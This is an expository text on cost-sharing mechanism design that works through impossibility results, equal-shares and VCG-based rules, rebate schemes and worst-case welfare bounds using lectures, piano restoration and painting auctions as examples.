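A biased rule, such as the one with thresholds x + 1 and x + 2, can satisfy equal treatment if people who bid the same amount always lose. But if the lectures' budget must balance, two people who both bid 1 must both win, so equal treatment requires them to pay the same price. The induction then rules out bias at lower bids too.

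This requires exact balance. If payments only have to cover the cost, the thresholds x + 1 and x + 2 qualify again, because any winner pays at least 1.

Non-bossiness also follows from the other conditions, whereas Basu and Mukherjee had to assume it to obtain a fixed common reserve for the painting. If someone changes their bid but still loses, the largest willing group among the others stays the same. If they still win, their threshold stays the same, and so do the price and the size of the group. The group must then have the same members, because a higher bid can add members but never remove any.

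This makes bias easier to detect than in an auction, where an auditor may have to compare two lists of bids. Suppose a mechanism for the lectures satisfies all the theorem's conditions except, perhaps, equal treatment. If it differs from the Shapley value mechanism, there is some list of bids at which two people both bid exactly 1 but pay different prices.

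## What happens when serving more people costs more per head?

A larger group lowers everyone's share of a fixed cost, but congestion raises the cost per head. Suppose a workshop restores one piano a week and pays 1 a week to store each piano until it is finished. One piano costs 1. With two, the first waits one week and the second two, so the total is 3. Three pianos cost 6, so the cost per head rises from 1 to 1.5 to 2. Schoppmann gives similar examples from traffic networks and from scheduling problems in which the cost is the total waiting time.

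### Two customers and a contradiction

If two customers each have one piano, no truthful mechanism can simultaneously satisfy individual rationality, no positive transfers, exact budget balance, consumer sovereignty and equal treatment. We can prove this with three pairs of bids.

- *Bids of 4 and 4.* As with the lectures, budget balance and consumer sovereignty put a ceiling on every threshold, here 3. Both customers therefore win, and equal treatment makes each pay 1.5. Anyone whose rival bids 4 has a threshold of 1.5.
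- *Bids of 4 and 1.2.* The second customer's threshold is 1.5, so they lose. The first wins alone and must pay exactly 1. Anyone whose rival bids 1.2 therefore has a threshold of 1.
- *Bids of 1.2 and 1.2.* Both customers have a threshold of 1, so both win. They pay 2 in total, but the cost is 3.

The proof doesn't depend on a tie-breaking rule, because nobody bids exactly their threshold. As with the lectures, equal welfare for equals would be enough.

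In general, let c₁ be the cost of serving one person and c₂ the cost of serving two. The contradiction arises whenever c₂/2 is greater than c₁, because we can then replace 1.2 with any bid between c₁ and c₂/2. If c₂/2 is at most c₁, the equal-shares rule for the lectures still works. Both people pay c₂/2 if both accept, and otherwise anyone who bids at least c₁ is served alone and pays c₁. The argument extends to larger groups if the mechanism never serves people who bid zero, since we can let all but two customers bid zero.

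Relaxing budget balance slightly, by letting the workshop collect up to β times its cost, doesn't help. Let p be the price each customer pays when both bid very high, so p is at least 1.5. A customer whose rival bids less than p can win alone, so their threshold is at most β. If some bid x lies between β and p, two customers who both bid x will both win and pay at most 2β in total, which must cover the cost of 3. If no such bid exists, β is at least p. Either way, β is at least 1.5. A posted price of 1.5 for everyone achieves this bound, but it charges a lone customer 50% more than the cost of serving them.

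### Why equal shares stop working

The Shapley value mechanism offers everyone an equal share of the cost and removes those who refuse. When the cost per head rises with the number of people served, the price can fall after someone leaves, which gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they value the service. If the two customers value it at 1.4 and 1.2, both refuse to pay 1.5 and nobody gets a piano restored. But if the first customer bids 1.6, only the second drops out, the price falls to 1, and the first customer gains 0.4.

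This procedure is truthful for the lectures because nobody's share rises as the group grows. A formula with that property can't cover rising costs without overcharging small groups. If each of two customers pays 1 when served alone, neither can pay more than 1 when both are served, so the workshop collects at most 2 of the 3 it needs. With k customers it collects at most k, while the cost is k(k + 1)/2. Brenner and Schäfer (2009), in *Cooperative Cost Sharing via Incremental Mechanisms*, say that such formulas unavoidably have poor budget balance in many problems, especially those with rising costs, and turn to mechanisms that charge people the cost they add.

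### Serving customers in a fixed order

The workshop can balance its budget by ranking the customers in advance. It offers the first customer a price of 1. It then offers the second a price equal to the added cost, which is 2 if the first accepted and 1 if not.

| Bids | First customer | Second customer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Pays 1 | Pays 2 | 3 |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | Pays 1 | Loses | 1 |
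| 0.8 and 1.2 | Loses | Pays 1 | 1 |

The rule is truthful because neither customer can affect their own price. Anyone who bids more than 2 wins, so the rule satisfies even uniform consumer sovereignty. But it violates equal treatment, since two customers who both bid 4 pay different prices.

With more customers, the workshop continues down the list, offering each person a price equal to the cost of adding them to those who have already accepted. These payments always add up to the total cost. *Incremental Cost Sharing* calls this a sequential stand-alone mechanism, and *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (2017) proves that it balances the budget for every cost function that never falls as more people join. The order can also depend on earlier answers. Schoppmann describes a version in which the first customer's answer determines who is next.

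For the pianos, it is best to be first in the order, whereas for the lectures it was best to be last.

Moulin and Shenker note that a designer can choose equal shares instead of a ranking when costs are submodular. If the cost per head rises as more people are served and payments must exactly equal the total cost, some inequality is unavoidable. With two customers, the ranking produces the least inequality possible.

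Suppose the mechanism need not treat customers equally but still meets the other conditions. When both customers bid above 3, they pay p₁ and p₂, which add up to 3. If the second customer bids less than p₂, the first can win alone by bidding high, so the first has a threshold of 1. The same is true with the roles reversed. If p₁ and p₂ were both above 1, both customers could therefore win by bidding slightly more than 1, and they would pay only 2 in total, not 3. So one price must be at most 1 and the other at least 2. The fixed order charges exactly 1 and 2. Any other choice, such as 0.5 and 2.5, widens the gap.

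### Smaller units and less inequality

The inequality shrinks if people buy something that comes in smaller units. In his 1999 paper on incremental cost sharing, Moulin considered users who can each demand several units of their own good. He found that, with rising costs, the mechanisms that resist manipulation by groups as well as individuals are those that sell one unit at a time at its marginal cost, with users taking turns in a sequence the designer fixes in advance.

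Suppose a total quantity q costs q², and two users each buy one unit. If each buys the whole unit at once, the first pays 1 and the second pays 3. If they alternate in half-units, the turns cost 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, so the first pays 1.5 and the second pays 2.5. If they alternate in tenths, they pay 1.9 and 2.1. As the increments shrink, both payments approach 2.

The limit is a formula from Moulin and Shenker's *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992). With n users, the one with the smallest demand pays 1/n of what it would cost if everyone demanded that amount. The user with the next smallest demand pays the same amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the extra cost if everyone but the first user demanded as much as the second, and so on. In the example, if the users demand 1 and 2, the first pays 2, which is half the cost of 2 units. The second pays 2 plus the whole extra cost of the third unit, 9 − 4 = 5,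 for a total of 7. Together they cover the total cost of 9. Users with equal demands always pay the same.

So the clash with equal treatment comes from indivisibility as well as rising costs, because two customers who each want a whole piano restored can't take turns buying a tenth of a restoration at a time.

Moulin found that when costs fall instead, serving users in a fixed order is almost the only method that resists group manipulation, unless each user wants at most one unit, as with the lectures.

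Juarez (2012), in *Group Strategyproof Cost Sharing*, links the two families to tie-breaking without assuming a particular cost function. Among mechanisms that resist group manipulation, those that always serve a bidder exactly at their threshold have shares that never rise as the group grows, while those that never serve such a bidder are sequential. Juarez recommends the first family when symmetry is required and the second when the good is scarce.

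### Giving up a different condition

A designer who wants to keep equal treatment can instead drop consumer sovereignty and give each customer a veto, as in the earlier rule for the lectures. The workshop then restores both pianos if both customers agree to pay 1.5 each, and otherwise restores neither.

Alternatively, we could drop truthfulness, let people decide whether to bring a piano, and charge everyone who does the average cost. If both customers value the service at 1.2, each gains 0.2 by coming alone but loses 0.3 if both come, so each customer's best choice depends on what the other does.

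Crès and Moulin (1999), in *Free Access to the Commons*, compare average-cost pricing with *random priority*, which draws the order by lot and offers each person the service at marginal cost. If both customers value the service at 1.6, both buy it at the average cost of 1.5, for a total gain of 0.2. Under random priority, the first customer pays 1 and the second refuses to pay 2, so the total gain is 0.6. Random priority can also serve too many people, but Crès and Moulin find that it tends to do so less. They measure crowding as the number of potential users divided by the number of units that users can afford. When this ratio is above 2.4, random priority creates much more surplus than average-cost pricing. Below 2.4, average-cost pricing is only slightly better.

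The designer can also let the workshop keep a profit. Under the VCG rule, a customer's threshold is the rival's bid, but never less than 1 or more than 2. If both customers bid 4, each pays 2 and the workshop makes a profit of 1. If they bid 1.5 and 1.2, only the first is served and pays 1.2, for a profit of 0.2. The rule is efficient and satisfies equal welfare for equals, consumer sovereignty and no envy.

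Mackenzie and Trudeau (2023) prove in *On Groves mechanisms for costly inclusion* that a truthful and efficient mechanism can cover its costs with voluntary payments if and only if, for every group it could serve, the amounts that each member adds to the cost of serving the rest sum to at least the group's cost. It must also be possible to remove any member and still serve the others. With two piano owners, each adds 2, and the sum of 4 exceeds their cost of 3. With two lecture viewers, each adds nothing, which doesn't cover their cost of 1. Mackenzie and Trudeau also prove that an efficient and truthful mechanism can be free of envy only if the cost depends solely on the number of winners and each additional winner costs at least as much as the last. They conclude that sacrificing efficiency for a balanced budget is easier to justify when costs fall than when they rise.

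### One object as the extreme case

As the cost of serving two people rises, so does the price the second person in a fixed order faces. If restoring two pianos costs 101, the second customer must pay 100. If the workshop can't restore a second piano at any cost, that customer has no winning bid.

Suppose a painter will accept only one commission, at a cost of 5. Exact balance then makes every threshold either 5 or infinite. Consumer sovereignty rules out infinite thresholds, so two people who bid 10 and 8 would both have to win. Consumer sovereignty is therefore impossible for two or more bidders, even without equal treatment, as it is for a painting that the seller already has.

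With two bidders, this restriction means the painter can rank them in advance but can't give the commission to whichever values it more. Suppose bidder 1 could win against some bid x above 5, and bidder 2 could win against some bid y above 5. If bidder 1 bid y and bidder 2 bid x, both would win, which can't happen. So at least one of them must lose whenever the other bids more than 5.

### Paying the losers

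People who jointly own an object can avoid this result by dropping the rule against positive transfers. Suppose four heirs bid 10, 8, 6 and 4 for a painting. In a second-price auction, the heir who bid 10 wins and pays 8, and the heirs would like to keep that money.

The heirs can't just split the winner's payment equally. Each would receive 2, but the second heir could bid 9.9 instead of 8, still lose, and receive about 2.48. The Bailey–Cavallo mechanism avoids this because each person's rebate is 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others, which doesn't depend on their own bid.

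- For the heirs who bid 10 and 8, the second-highest bid among the others is 6, so each receives 1.5.
- For the heirs who bid 6 and 4, it is 8, so each receives 2.

The rebates total 7, which leaves 1 of the 8. In general, the amount left over is 2/n times the difference between the second- and third-highest bids, so the mechanism never runs a deficit. Consumer sovereignty holds because any heir can outbid the others. Equals always have equal welfare.

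The last 1 has to go to someone outside the group. Mackenzie and Trudeau note that efficiency and exact balance also conflict for existing objects. With two heirs, voluntary participation rules out any rebate. If one heir bids zero, the price is zero, so there is no money to return. That heir's rebate depends only on the other's bid, so it must be zero whatever the other bids.

With more heirs, better rebate rules exist. Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, measures the loss as the money left over divided by the value of the efficient allocation, and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. For one object and n people, the minimum is

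(n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1).

| Heirs | Worst-case loss under Bailey–Cavallo | Smallest possible worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 43% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% |
| 7 | 29% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 2% |

For four heirs, Moulin's optimal rule gives each person 2/7 of the second-highest bid among the others, minus 1/7 of the third-highest. With bids of 10, 8, 6 and 4, the rebates are about 1.14, 1.14, 1.71 and 1.43. They total 5.43, leaving 2.57, more than under the Bailey–Cavallo mechanism. The optimal rule guarantees only a better worst case. If the bids are 10, 10, 0 and 0, it leaves 4.29 while Bailey–Cavallo leaves 5. But if all four heirs bid 10, it leaves 4.29 while Bailey–Cavallo leaves nothing.

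Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, also try to get as close as possible to a balanced budget in the worst case. Moulin reports that they found the same rule independently, using a different measure, the money left over as a share of the auction's revenue. He objects that revenue can be tiny compared with what is at stake. For example, if the bids are 1,000, 1, 0 and 0, the auction raises only 1, so losing all of it hardly matters to the heirs.

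When there is only one object, the optimal rule never leaves anyone worse off for taking part. With several identical objects, requiring this can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose four heirs share three prints. A rule that may leave some heirs worse off can limit the worst-case loss to a fifth of the prints' value. If participation must be voluntary, no rule improves on the ordinary auction, which loses the entire value in the worst case.

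### Giving the money to an excluded bidder

The heirs can balance the budget exactly by choosing one heir in advance to receive the auction's proceeds instead of bidding. If they choose the heir who values the painting at 4, the first heir still wins and pays the excluded heir 8. The rule is truthful because the excluded heir has no influence on the auction and the bidders receive none of the proceeds.

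The loss in value depends on which heir they exclude. If they exclude the one who values the painting at 10, the second heir wins and pays 6. The excluded heir receives the 6, but the painting goes to someone who values it 2 less.

| Scheme for values of 10, 8, 6 and 4 | Money left over | Total gain of the four heirs |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction without rebates | 8 | 2 |
| Bailey–Cavallo mechanism | 1 | 9 |
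| Moulin's worst-case optimal rule | 2.57 | 7.43 |
| Exclude the heir with the value of 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Exclude the heir with the value of 10 | 0 | 8 |

All the schemes that pay heirs violate the rule against positive transfers. The two rebate rules also fail to balance exactly. The exclusion schemes balance exactly, but they violate equal treatment, are inefficient and deny the excluded heir consumer sovereignty.

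With at least two identical objects, the designer can keep consumer sovereignty. In a scheme that Moulin credits to Jason Hartline, one person receives an object free, plus the proceeds from auctioning the other objects among everyone else. If there are two prints and the favoured heir is the one with the value of 4, that heir gets a print and 8 in cash, while the heir with the value of 10 buys the other print for 8. Everyone else can still win a print by bidding high enough. With a single painting, the favoured heir would take it and nobody else could win. The scheme balances the budget, but the prints go to people who value them at 10 and 4 instead of 10 and 8. With p objects, the worst-case loss is 1/p of the maximum possible value.

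### Sharing a workshop's profit

Rising production costs allow another kind of rebate. Suppose the piano owners also own shares in the workshop, which uses the VCG rule. With bids of 4 and 1.8, the first customer wins and pays 1.8, for a profit of 0.8. If the second customer had a fixed 10% share of the profit, they could bid 1.99 and still lose, but the higher price would increase their dividend. A fixed share therefore makes the mechanism untruthful.

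In their 2026 paper on shareholding auctions, Mackenzie and Trudeau let the bids determine the shares. All bidders, whether they win or lose, receive the same share, and the designer keeps the rest of the profit. They prove that these auctions are exactly the truthful mechanisms that are efficient, free of envy and voluntary. The Bailey–Cavallo mechanism is excluded because it allows envy.

Public housing is one suggested application. In Singapore, over 80% of resident households live in public housing, and construction starts only after the homes have been allocated. Governments usually allocate such homes by lottery at a low price, so the losers envy the winners. A shareholding auction would instead use some of the profit to subsidize winners and losers equally, by making homes cheaper for the winners and paying the losers.

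Such auctions differ from the VCG rule only if there are at least three distinct marginal costs. A single painting has only two (zero and infinity), as does the workshop with two customers (1 and 2). A third customer adds a marginal cost of 3, which makes it possible to share some of the profit without causing envy.

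## How much welfare is lost, and which requirement is responsible?

Suppose four people value the recorded lectures at 0.99, 0.49, 0.33 and 0.24. The lectures cost 1 and are worth 2.05 to the four together, but the Shapley value mechanism serves nobody. The fourth person refuses to pay 1/4, the third then refuses 1/3, the second refuses 1/2, and the first refuses to pay the full cost. The social cost (the cost incurred plus the value of everyone left out) is 2.05, compared with 1 if everyone were served.

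As the four values approach 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, this ratio approaches 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. With k people whose values approach 1, 1/2, ..., 1/k from below, it approaches the harmonic number H_k.

### The worst case for equal shares

No list of values gives a worse ratio. Suppose the mechanism serves m of the k people, where m may be zero. The loser with the highest value must value the lectures at less than 1/(m + 1), because otherwise that person and the m winners would all accept an equal split. Similarly, the next loser's value is below 1/(m + 2), and so on down to 1/k. The social cost is the sum of the losers' values, plus the cost of 1 if anyone is served, so it is below H_k. The lowest achievable social cost is 1 if the total value is at least 1. If the total is less than 1, the mechanism produces nothing, which is optimal.

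Massó and colleagues measure the loss as a difference in welfare rather than a ratio. In the example, the best outcome has welfare 1.05 and the mechanism achieves zero. The worst-case loss for k people is 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k, which is H_k − 1.

H_k grows slowly, from about 2.9 for ten people to 5.2 for a hundred and 14.4 for a million. The loss also matters less when the lectures are worth much more than they cost, as Roughgarden and Sundararajan point out. With ten people, the loss is at most 1.93. If the lectures are worth 10 in total, the achievable welfare is 9, and the mechanism secures at least about 79% of it.

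A fixed cost is also an unfavourable case. If serving k people costs √k, for example, equal shares keep the social cost within a factor of 2 of the minimum, however many people there are. Roughgarden and Sundararajan find that for a cost of k^d, with d between 0 and 1, the factor is roughly 1/d when k is large. It grows without limit only at d = 0, where the cost is fixed.

The same harmonic loss appears in a scheme that uses no money. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies researchers who share a telescope over many nights. Each researcher gets a budget of artificial credits and spends them through a mechanism such as equal shares. In the equilibrium the paper studies, no group could use its own share of the nights to make every member better off by a factor of more than about H_n, where n is the number of researchers.

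### Equal treatment and unequal shares

The uniqueness theorem of Dobzinski and colleagues implies that H_k is also the lowest worst-case ratio that any deterministic, truthful and budget-balanced mechanism with equal treatment can achieve. The theorem assumes consumer sovereignty and upper semi-continuity, but the bound holds without either. A mechanism without consumer sovereignty has an unbounded ratio, so it can't do better. A different rule for ties would also serve nobody in the example, because none of the four values equals a possible price.

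The bound does use equal treatment, but the simplest rules that charge people different amounts lose more welfare. If two people have shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and value the lectures at 0.66 and 0.99, neither gets them. The first refuses to pay 2/3, and the second then refuses to pay the full cost alone. The social cost is 1.65, whereas with equal shares it never exceeds 1.5 for two people.

In general, consider any formula that divides the cost among the members of each group so that nobody's share rises as the group grows. In the full group of k people, someone must pay at least 1/k. If that person's value is just below their share, they drop out. Someone in the remaining group must then pay at least 1/(k − 1), and they also drop out if their value is just below their share. Continuing in this way gives a list of values that total almost H_k or more, at which the mechanism serves nobody.

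Other deterministic rules don't help two people either. Massó and colleagues prove this even for mechanisms that may collect more than the cost:

- Suppose the values are 0.99 and 0.49. If the mechanism serves nobody, the social cost is 1.48. If it serves anyone, it must serve both, because neither would pay the whole cost. The second person then pays at most 0.49.
- Suppose the values are 0.49 and 0.99. By the same argument, the mechanism either has a social cost of 1.48 or charges the first person at most 0.49.
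- If the mechanism serves both people in both cases, then each has a threshold of at most 0.49 when the other bids 0.99. When both bid 0.99, both win and pay at most 0.98 in total, which doesn't cover the cost.

So the social cost must be 1.48 at one of the first two lists, and values closer to 1 and 1/2 raise the bound to 1.5. This bound equals H_2, so equal treatment causes no additional welfare loss here.

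### Splitting the cost at random

Dobzinski and colleagues show that randomisation lowers the two-person ratio to 1.25. One way is to draw a number x uniformly between 0 and 1, then offer the lectures to the first person for x and to the second for 1 − x. If either refuses, anyone who bids at least 1 can still get in by paying the full cost. Each possible x gives a truthful rule that balances the budget, and nobody can influence the draw.

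Suppose both values are below 1 and add up to 1 + s. Both people accept with probability s, since x must be at most the first value and 1 − x at most the second. The social cost is 1 if they accept and 1 + s if they don't, so on average it is

s + (1 − s)(1 + s) = 1 + s − s².

This is largest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1.25. If the first person's value is at least 1 and the second's is v, the second gets in with probability v. The average social cost is then 1 + v(1 − v), which is also at most 1.25.

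No other lottery over exactly balanced, truthful rules with consumer sovereignty improves on this. Under any such rule, two people who both bid above 1 both win and pay 1 in total. If the first person changes their bid but keeps it above 1, their own price stays the same, so the second person's must too. The rule therefore has fixed shares x and 1 − x, and lotteries can differ only in how they draw x.

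Suppose one person bids 2 and the other bids 0.49. The low bidder is served only when x is at least 0.51 if they are the second person, and only when x is at most 0.49 if they are the first. These events can't both happen, so at least one has probability at most 1/2. When the bids are assigned in that order, the average social cost is at least 1 + 0.49/2 = 1.245. This argument doesn't cover lotteries that balance the budget only on average.

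A mechanism with a better worst case can still lose more welfare on average. If two people's values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the achievable welfare averages 1/6. Equal shares lose a quarter of it, while the random split loses half. The *2020 Fiscal Year Research-status Report* in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, ranks the two the same way in this case.

### Why lotteries can't remove the logarithm

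For larger groups, lotteries can improve the ratio by at most a constant factor. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that, even with lotteries, no truthful mechanism that covers its costs has a ratio below a fixed fraction of H_k. Onyeze and colleagues quote the fraction as 1/16.

The values 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... are awkward because no single price raises more than the cost. At a price of 1/j, exactly j people buy. The proof draws values at random from a distribution with a similar property. *Cost-Recovering Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2013) uses a version in which each of k people has a value of a/(4k). The number a is drawn independently for each person, and the probability that a is at least z is 1/z − 1/k for any z between 1 and k. Otherwise a is zero. The argument then has three steps:

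1. A bidder's threshold depends only on the others' bids, which reveal nothing about that bidder's own value. The mechanism is in effect posting a price. A price of z/(4k) sells with probability at most 1/z, so it earns at most 1/(4k) on average. The payments of all k people average at most 1/4.
2. Payments must cover the cost of 1 whenever the mechanism produces the lectures, so it produces them at most a quarter of the time.
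3. The total value averages (ln k)/4 and usually stays close to that. At least three quarters of the time, the mechanism loses all of it, so the average social cost is at least about (3/16) ln k.

Admitting everybody would always have a social cost of 1, so at least one list of values must have a ratio as high as this average. A random price earns no more than the best fixed price, so lotteries don't affect the argument. Since ln k and H_k differ by less than 1, the bound is a constant times H_k for large k.

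*Cost-Recovering Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* also shows that the logarithmic welfare loss remains even if payments need to cover the cost only on average and honesty needs to be the best policy only on average, given what people believe about each other's values.

The designer could also require payments to cover only a fraction 1/β of the cost. If we divide all the values in the proof by β, the mechanism can still produce the lectures at most a quarter of the time, and it loses a total value of (ln k)/(4β). The ratio is then at least a constant times H_k/β.

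For example, a sponsor could pay half the cost, so that each of m winners pays 1/(2m). With a hundred people, this lowers the worst-case ratio from 5.2 to 3.1. In the worst case, one person now pays 1/2 and gets in alone, while the others have values just below 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on. But the subsidy creates a new kind of waste, which Roughgarden and Sundararajan include in their analysis. Someone who values the lectures at 0.5 can now get them made at a cost of 1, even if nobody else is interested.

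### Collecting more than the cost

Mazorra says it is known that no truthful mechanism without a deficit, deterministic or randomised, has a ratio below H_n for n people. This is correct only up to a constant factor. The random split for two people has a ratio below H_2, and Massó and colleagues' deterministic, anonymous mechanism for three people has a ratio below H_3, though it sometimes collects more than the cost.

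They slightly change the thresholds of the Shapley value mechanism, whose worst-case loss for three people is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. In the best version, each person's threshold depends on the other two bids as follows, where each range includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| Lower of the other two bids | Higher of the other two bids | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Below 0.5 | 1 |
| Below 0.3 | 0.5 or more | 0.5 |
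| 0.3 to 0.4 | Below 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.5 or more | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Below 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.7 or more | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.4 |

With values of 0.99, 0.49 and 0.33, equal shares leave everyone without the lectures. Under the new thresholds, the first person pays 0.7 and the third pays 0.3, which covers the cost. The second person is still excluded because their value of 0.49 is below their threshold of 0.5. The welfare loss is 0.49 instead of 0.81.

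This improvement leads to a surplus elsewhere. Suppose the bids are 1, 1 and 0.45. The first two people each have a threshold of 0.3, so the third must pay 0.4. Anyone whose two rivals both bid 1 therefore has a threshold of 0.4. If all three people bid 1, they pay 1.2 in total, which leaves a surplus of 0.2, the largest that can occur.

Massó and colleagues replace the threshold of 1/3 with 1/3 − ε in some cases and 1/3 + 2ε in others, choosing ε to balance two bad cases. Values just below 1, 1/2 and 1/3 − ε cause a loss of almost 5/6 − ε, while values just below 1, 1/3 + 2ε and 1/3 + 2ε cause a loss of almost 2/3 + 4ε. The two losses are equal at ε = 1/30, which gives the thresholds in the table and a worst-case loss of 4/5. The corresponding ratio of social costs falls from 1.83 to 1.8.

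### Two fairness conditions that rule out the improvement

The new mechanism can exclude the person with the middle value while admitting someone who values the lectures less. This violates *weak envy-freeness*, which requires that anyone who bids more than a winner also wins. It also violates *weak demand monotonicity*, which requires that nobody loses access unless someone lowers their bid. With bids of 0.8, 0.45 and 0.35, the first and third people win. If the second person raises their bid to 0.6, the first two win and the third loses.

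Massó and colleagues prove that any truthful, individually rational mechanism that avoids a deficit and satisfies either condition has a worst-case loss at least as large as that of equal shares. Their theorem holds for any number of people and assumes neither equal treatment nor exact budget balance. For three people, we can follow the proof using values of 0.999, 0.499 and 0.333, which total 1.831. A mechanism whose loss is always below 0.831 must serve someone at these values, regardless of who has which value. Nobody would pay the full cost alone, so the mechanism must serve at least two people.

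Under weak envy-freeness, the two people with the highest values must be among the winners. The person who values the good at 0.499 therefore wins and pays at most that much. If they raise their bid to 0.999, their price stays the same. With bids of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.333, the two high bidders thus pay at most 0.998 between them, so the third person must also win for the payments to cover the cost. Anyone whose two rivals both bid 0.999 therefore has a threshold of at most 0.333. If all three people bid 0.999, they all win and pay at most 0.999 in total, leaving a deficit.

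Weak demand monotonicity leads to the same contradiction. We again only need to show that the third person wins when the bids are 0.999, 0.999 and 0.333. If either of the first two people lowers their bid to 0.499, the mechanism must still serve someone. If the third person wins in either case, they still win when that bid goes back up. If they win in neither, the first two share the cost in both cases. Each then has a threshold of at most 0.499 when the other bids 0.999, so when both bid 0.999 they pay at most 0.998 together, and the third person's payment is again necessary.

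These results leave open whether an exactly balanced, deterministic mechanism could beat equal shares by treating three or more people unequally. For three people, the best ratio lies between 1.5 and 11/6 (about 1.83). It can't be below 1.5 because when the third person bids zero, they pay nothing and the argument for two people applies. A mechanism that beats equal shares would have to violate both weak fairness conditions. Massó and colleagues suggest that equal shares may well be optimal under exact balance.

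Later improvements concern related problems. Hashimoto and Saitoh (2015), in *Strategy-proof cost sharing under increasing returns*, construct deterministic "hybrid rules" with a lower worst-case loss than average-cost pricing. These rules are anonymous and free of envy, so for the lectures they couldn't beat equal shares without a deficit or involuntary payments. Hashimoto and Shiozawa (2018), in *Strategy-Proofness and Efficiency of Probabilistic Mechanisms for Excludable Public Good*, improve on equal shares for a good like the lectures, but their mechanisms use lotteries.

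### Combining VCG with equal shares

If a surplus is acceptable, a hybrid of the VCG rule and equal shares limits the loss for many other goods as well. Georgiou and Swamy, in *Black-Box Reductions for Cost-Sharing Mechanism Design*, describe a general method that includes the following mechanism:

1. Use the VCG rule to find the group that maximises welfare.
2. Offer each member an equal share of the group's cost, remove those who refuse, and repeat with the new group until everyone accepts.
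3. Charge each winner their threshold, which is the lowest bid that would still have won.

Suppose a minibus costs 1 to hire and has three seats. Four people bid 0.9, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.34. The VCG rule selects the three highest bidders, who all accept a share of 1/3. But each of them also had to outbid the fourth person to be selected, so each pays 0.34. The total of 1.02 more than covers the cost.

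The thresholds always cover the cost because a winner who had bid less than the final share would have dropped out. The mechanism is truthful because a winner who raises their bid doesn't change the group the VCG rule selects, so a higher bid never makes them lose.

To bound the loss, suppose the efficient group costs C. When j people remain, anyone who drops out has a value below C/j. Even if everyone leaves, their values add up to at most C × H_n, where n is the number of people and H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The social cost is therefore at most H_n times the minimum. This holds for any cost function that never falls as the group grows, even if the cost per head rises, in which case exact balance conflicts with equal treatment.

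For the lectures, the hybrid reduces to the Shapley value mechanism. The VCG rule first selects everybody if their total value is at least 1, and then only those willing to pay an equal share of the cost stay. For the piano workshop, the hybrid reduces to the VCG rule, because the VCG winners are always willing to pay the average cost.

Another mechanism, the *potential mechanism*, uses the VCG rule with an inflated cost. It selects the group that maximises the total of its members' bids minus H_j, where j is the size of the group, and charges each winner the loss that their presence causes the others under this objective. If ties favour larger groups, four people who bid 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 all get the lectures, but each pays their full bid, so together they pay 2.08 for lectures that cost 1.

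*Combinatorial Cost Sharing* shows that this is hard to avoid. It considers all VCG-type rules for the lectures that use a symmetric inflated cost and always cover the true cost. If the ratio of such a rule grows even slightly more slowly than n, then at some list of values the rule both loses a logarithmic factor and collects a logarithmic multiple of the cost.

### When the lecturer can't exclude anyone

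The losses are much larger if the lecturer must admit either everybody or nobody. Mazorra shows that a truthful mechanism without a deficit then has a ratio of at least n − 1 + 1/n. Suppose n people all value the lectures at just under 1. If the mechanism doesn't produce them, the social cost is almost n. If it does, someone pays at least 1/n. If that person's value were just below 1/n instead, they would not be admitted, so nobody would be, and the social cost would be almost n − 1 + 1/n. For a hundred people, this is about 99, compared with 5.2 for equal shares with exclusion.

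If no value can exceed 1, the equal-shares rule that gives everyone a veto achieves this bound. But if values can be larger, Mazorra's bound is far too low. If two people each value the lectures at 100 and the mechanism produces the lectures, at least one person must pay 1/2 or more. If that person's value falls to 0.49, the mechanism has to deny the other person lectures worth 100. Replacing 100 with ever larger values makes the ratio grow without limit.

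### The requirements behind the logarithm

When people can be excluded from the good, the logarithmic welfare loss comes from requiring truthfulness, voluntary payments and full coverage of the cost together. The VCG rule avoids this loss by running a deficit, and charging people in proportion to their bids would avoid it if they bid honestly.

Guo's anonymous mechanism for the bridge shows that the welfare loss becomes negligible in large populations if payments need not be voluntary, even when nobody can be shut out.

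Equal treatment has a much smaller effect. Dropping it can reduce the ratio by at most a constant factor, and does not improve a deterministic mechanism when there are two people.

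## What changes when bidders can collude or invent extra identities?

In a truthful mechanism, no bidder can gain by lying alone, but bidders may still gain by colluding. In the second-price auction with bids of 10, 8 and 6, the first bidder wins and pays 8. If the second bidder bids zero as a favour, the price falls to 6. The first bidder gains 2, and the second loses nothing because they would not have won.

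A mechanism is *group-strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. *Weak group-strategyproofness* rules out only coalitions whose members all gain. The second-price auction satisfies the weak version. Only the winner can gain, so a coalition whose members all gain could have only one member, and truthfulness already prevents a single bidder from gaining by misreporting.

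### Collusion over a single painting

For one painting and at least two bidders, no group-strategyproof mechanism satisfies consumer sovereignty, individual rationality and no positive transfers. This holds even for the weaker version of consumer sovereignty, in which the winning bid may depend on the others' bids.

To see this with two bidders, suppose bidder 2 bids either 3 or 7. By consumer sovereignty, bidder 1 has a bid that wins in both cases. Bidder 2 loses either way, so they could choose whichever bid gives bidder 1 the lower price. Group-strategyproofness therefore requires bidder 1 to face the same threshold in both cases. The argument works for any two bids, so bidder 1 faces a fixed price, and so does bidder 2. If both bid above their prices, both must win, which is impossible with a single good. With more bidders, the same argument works if the rest bid zero.

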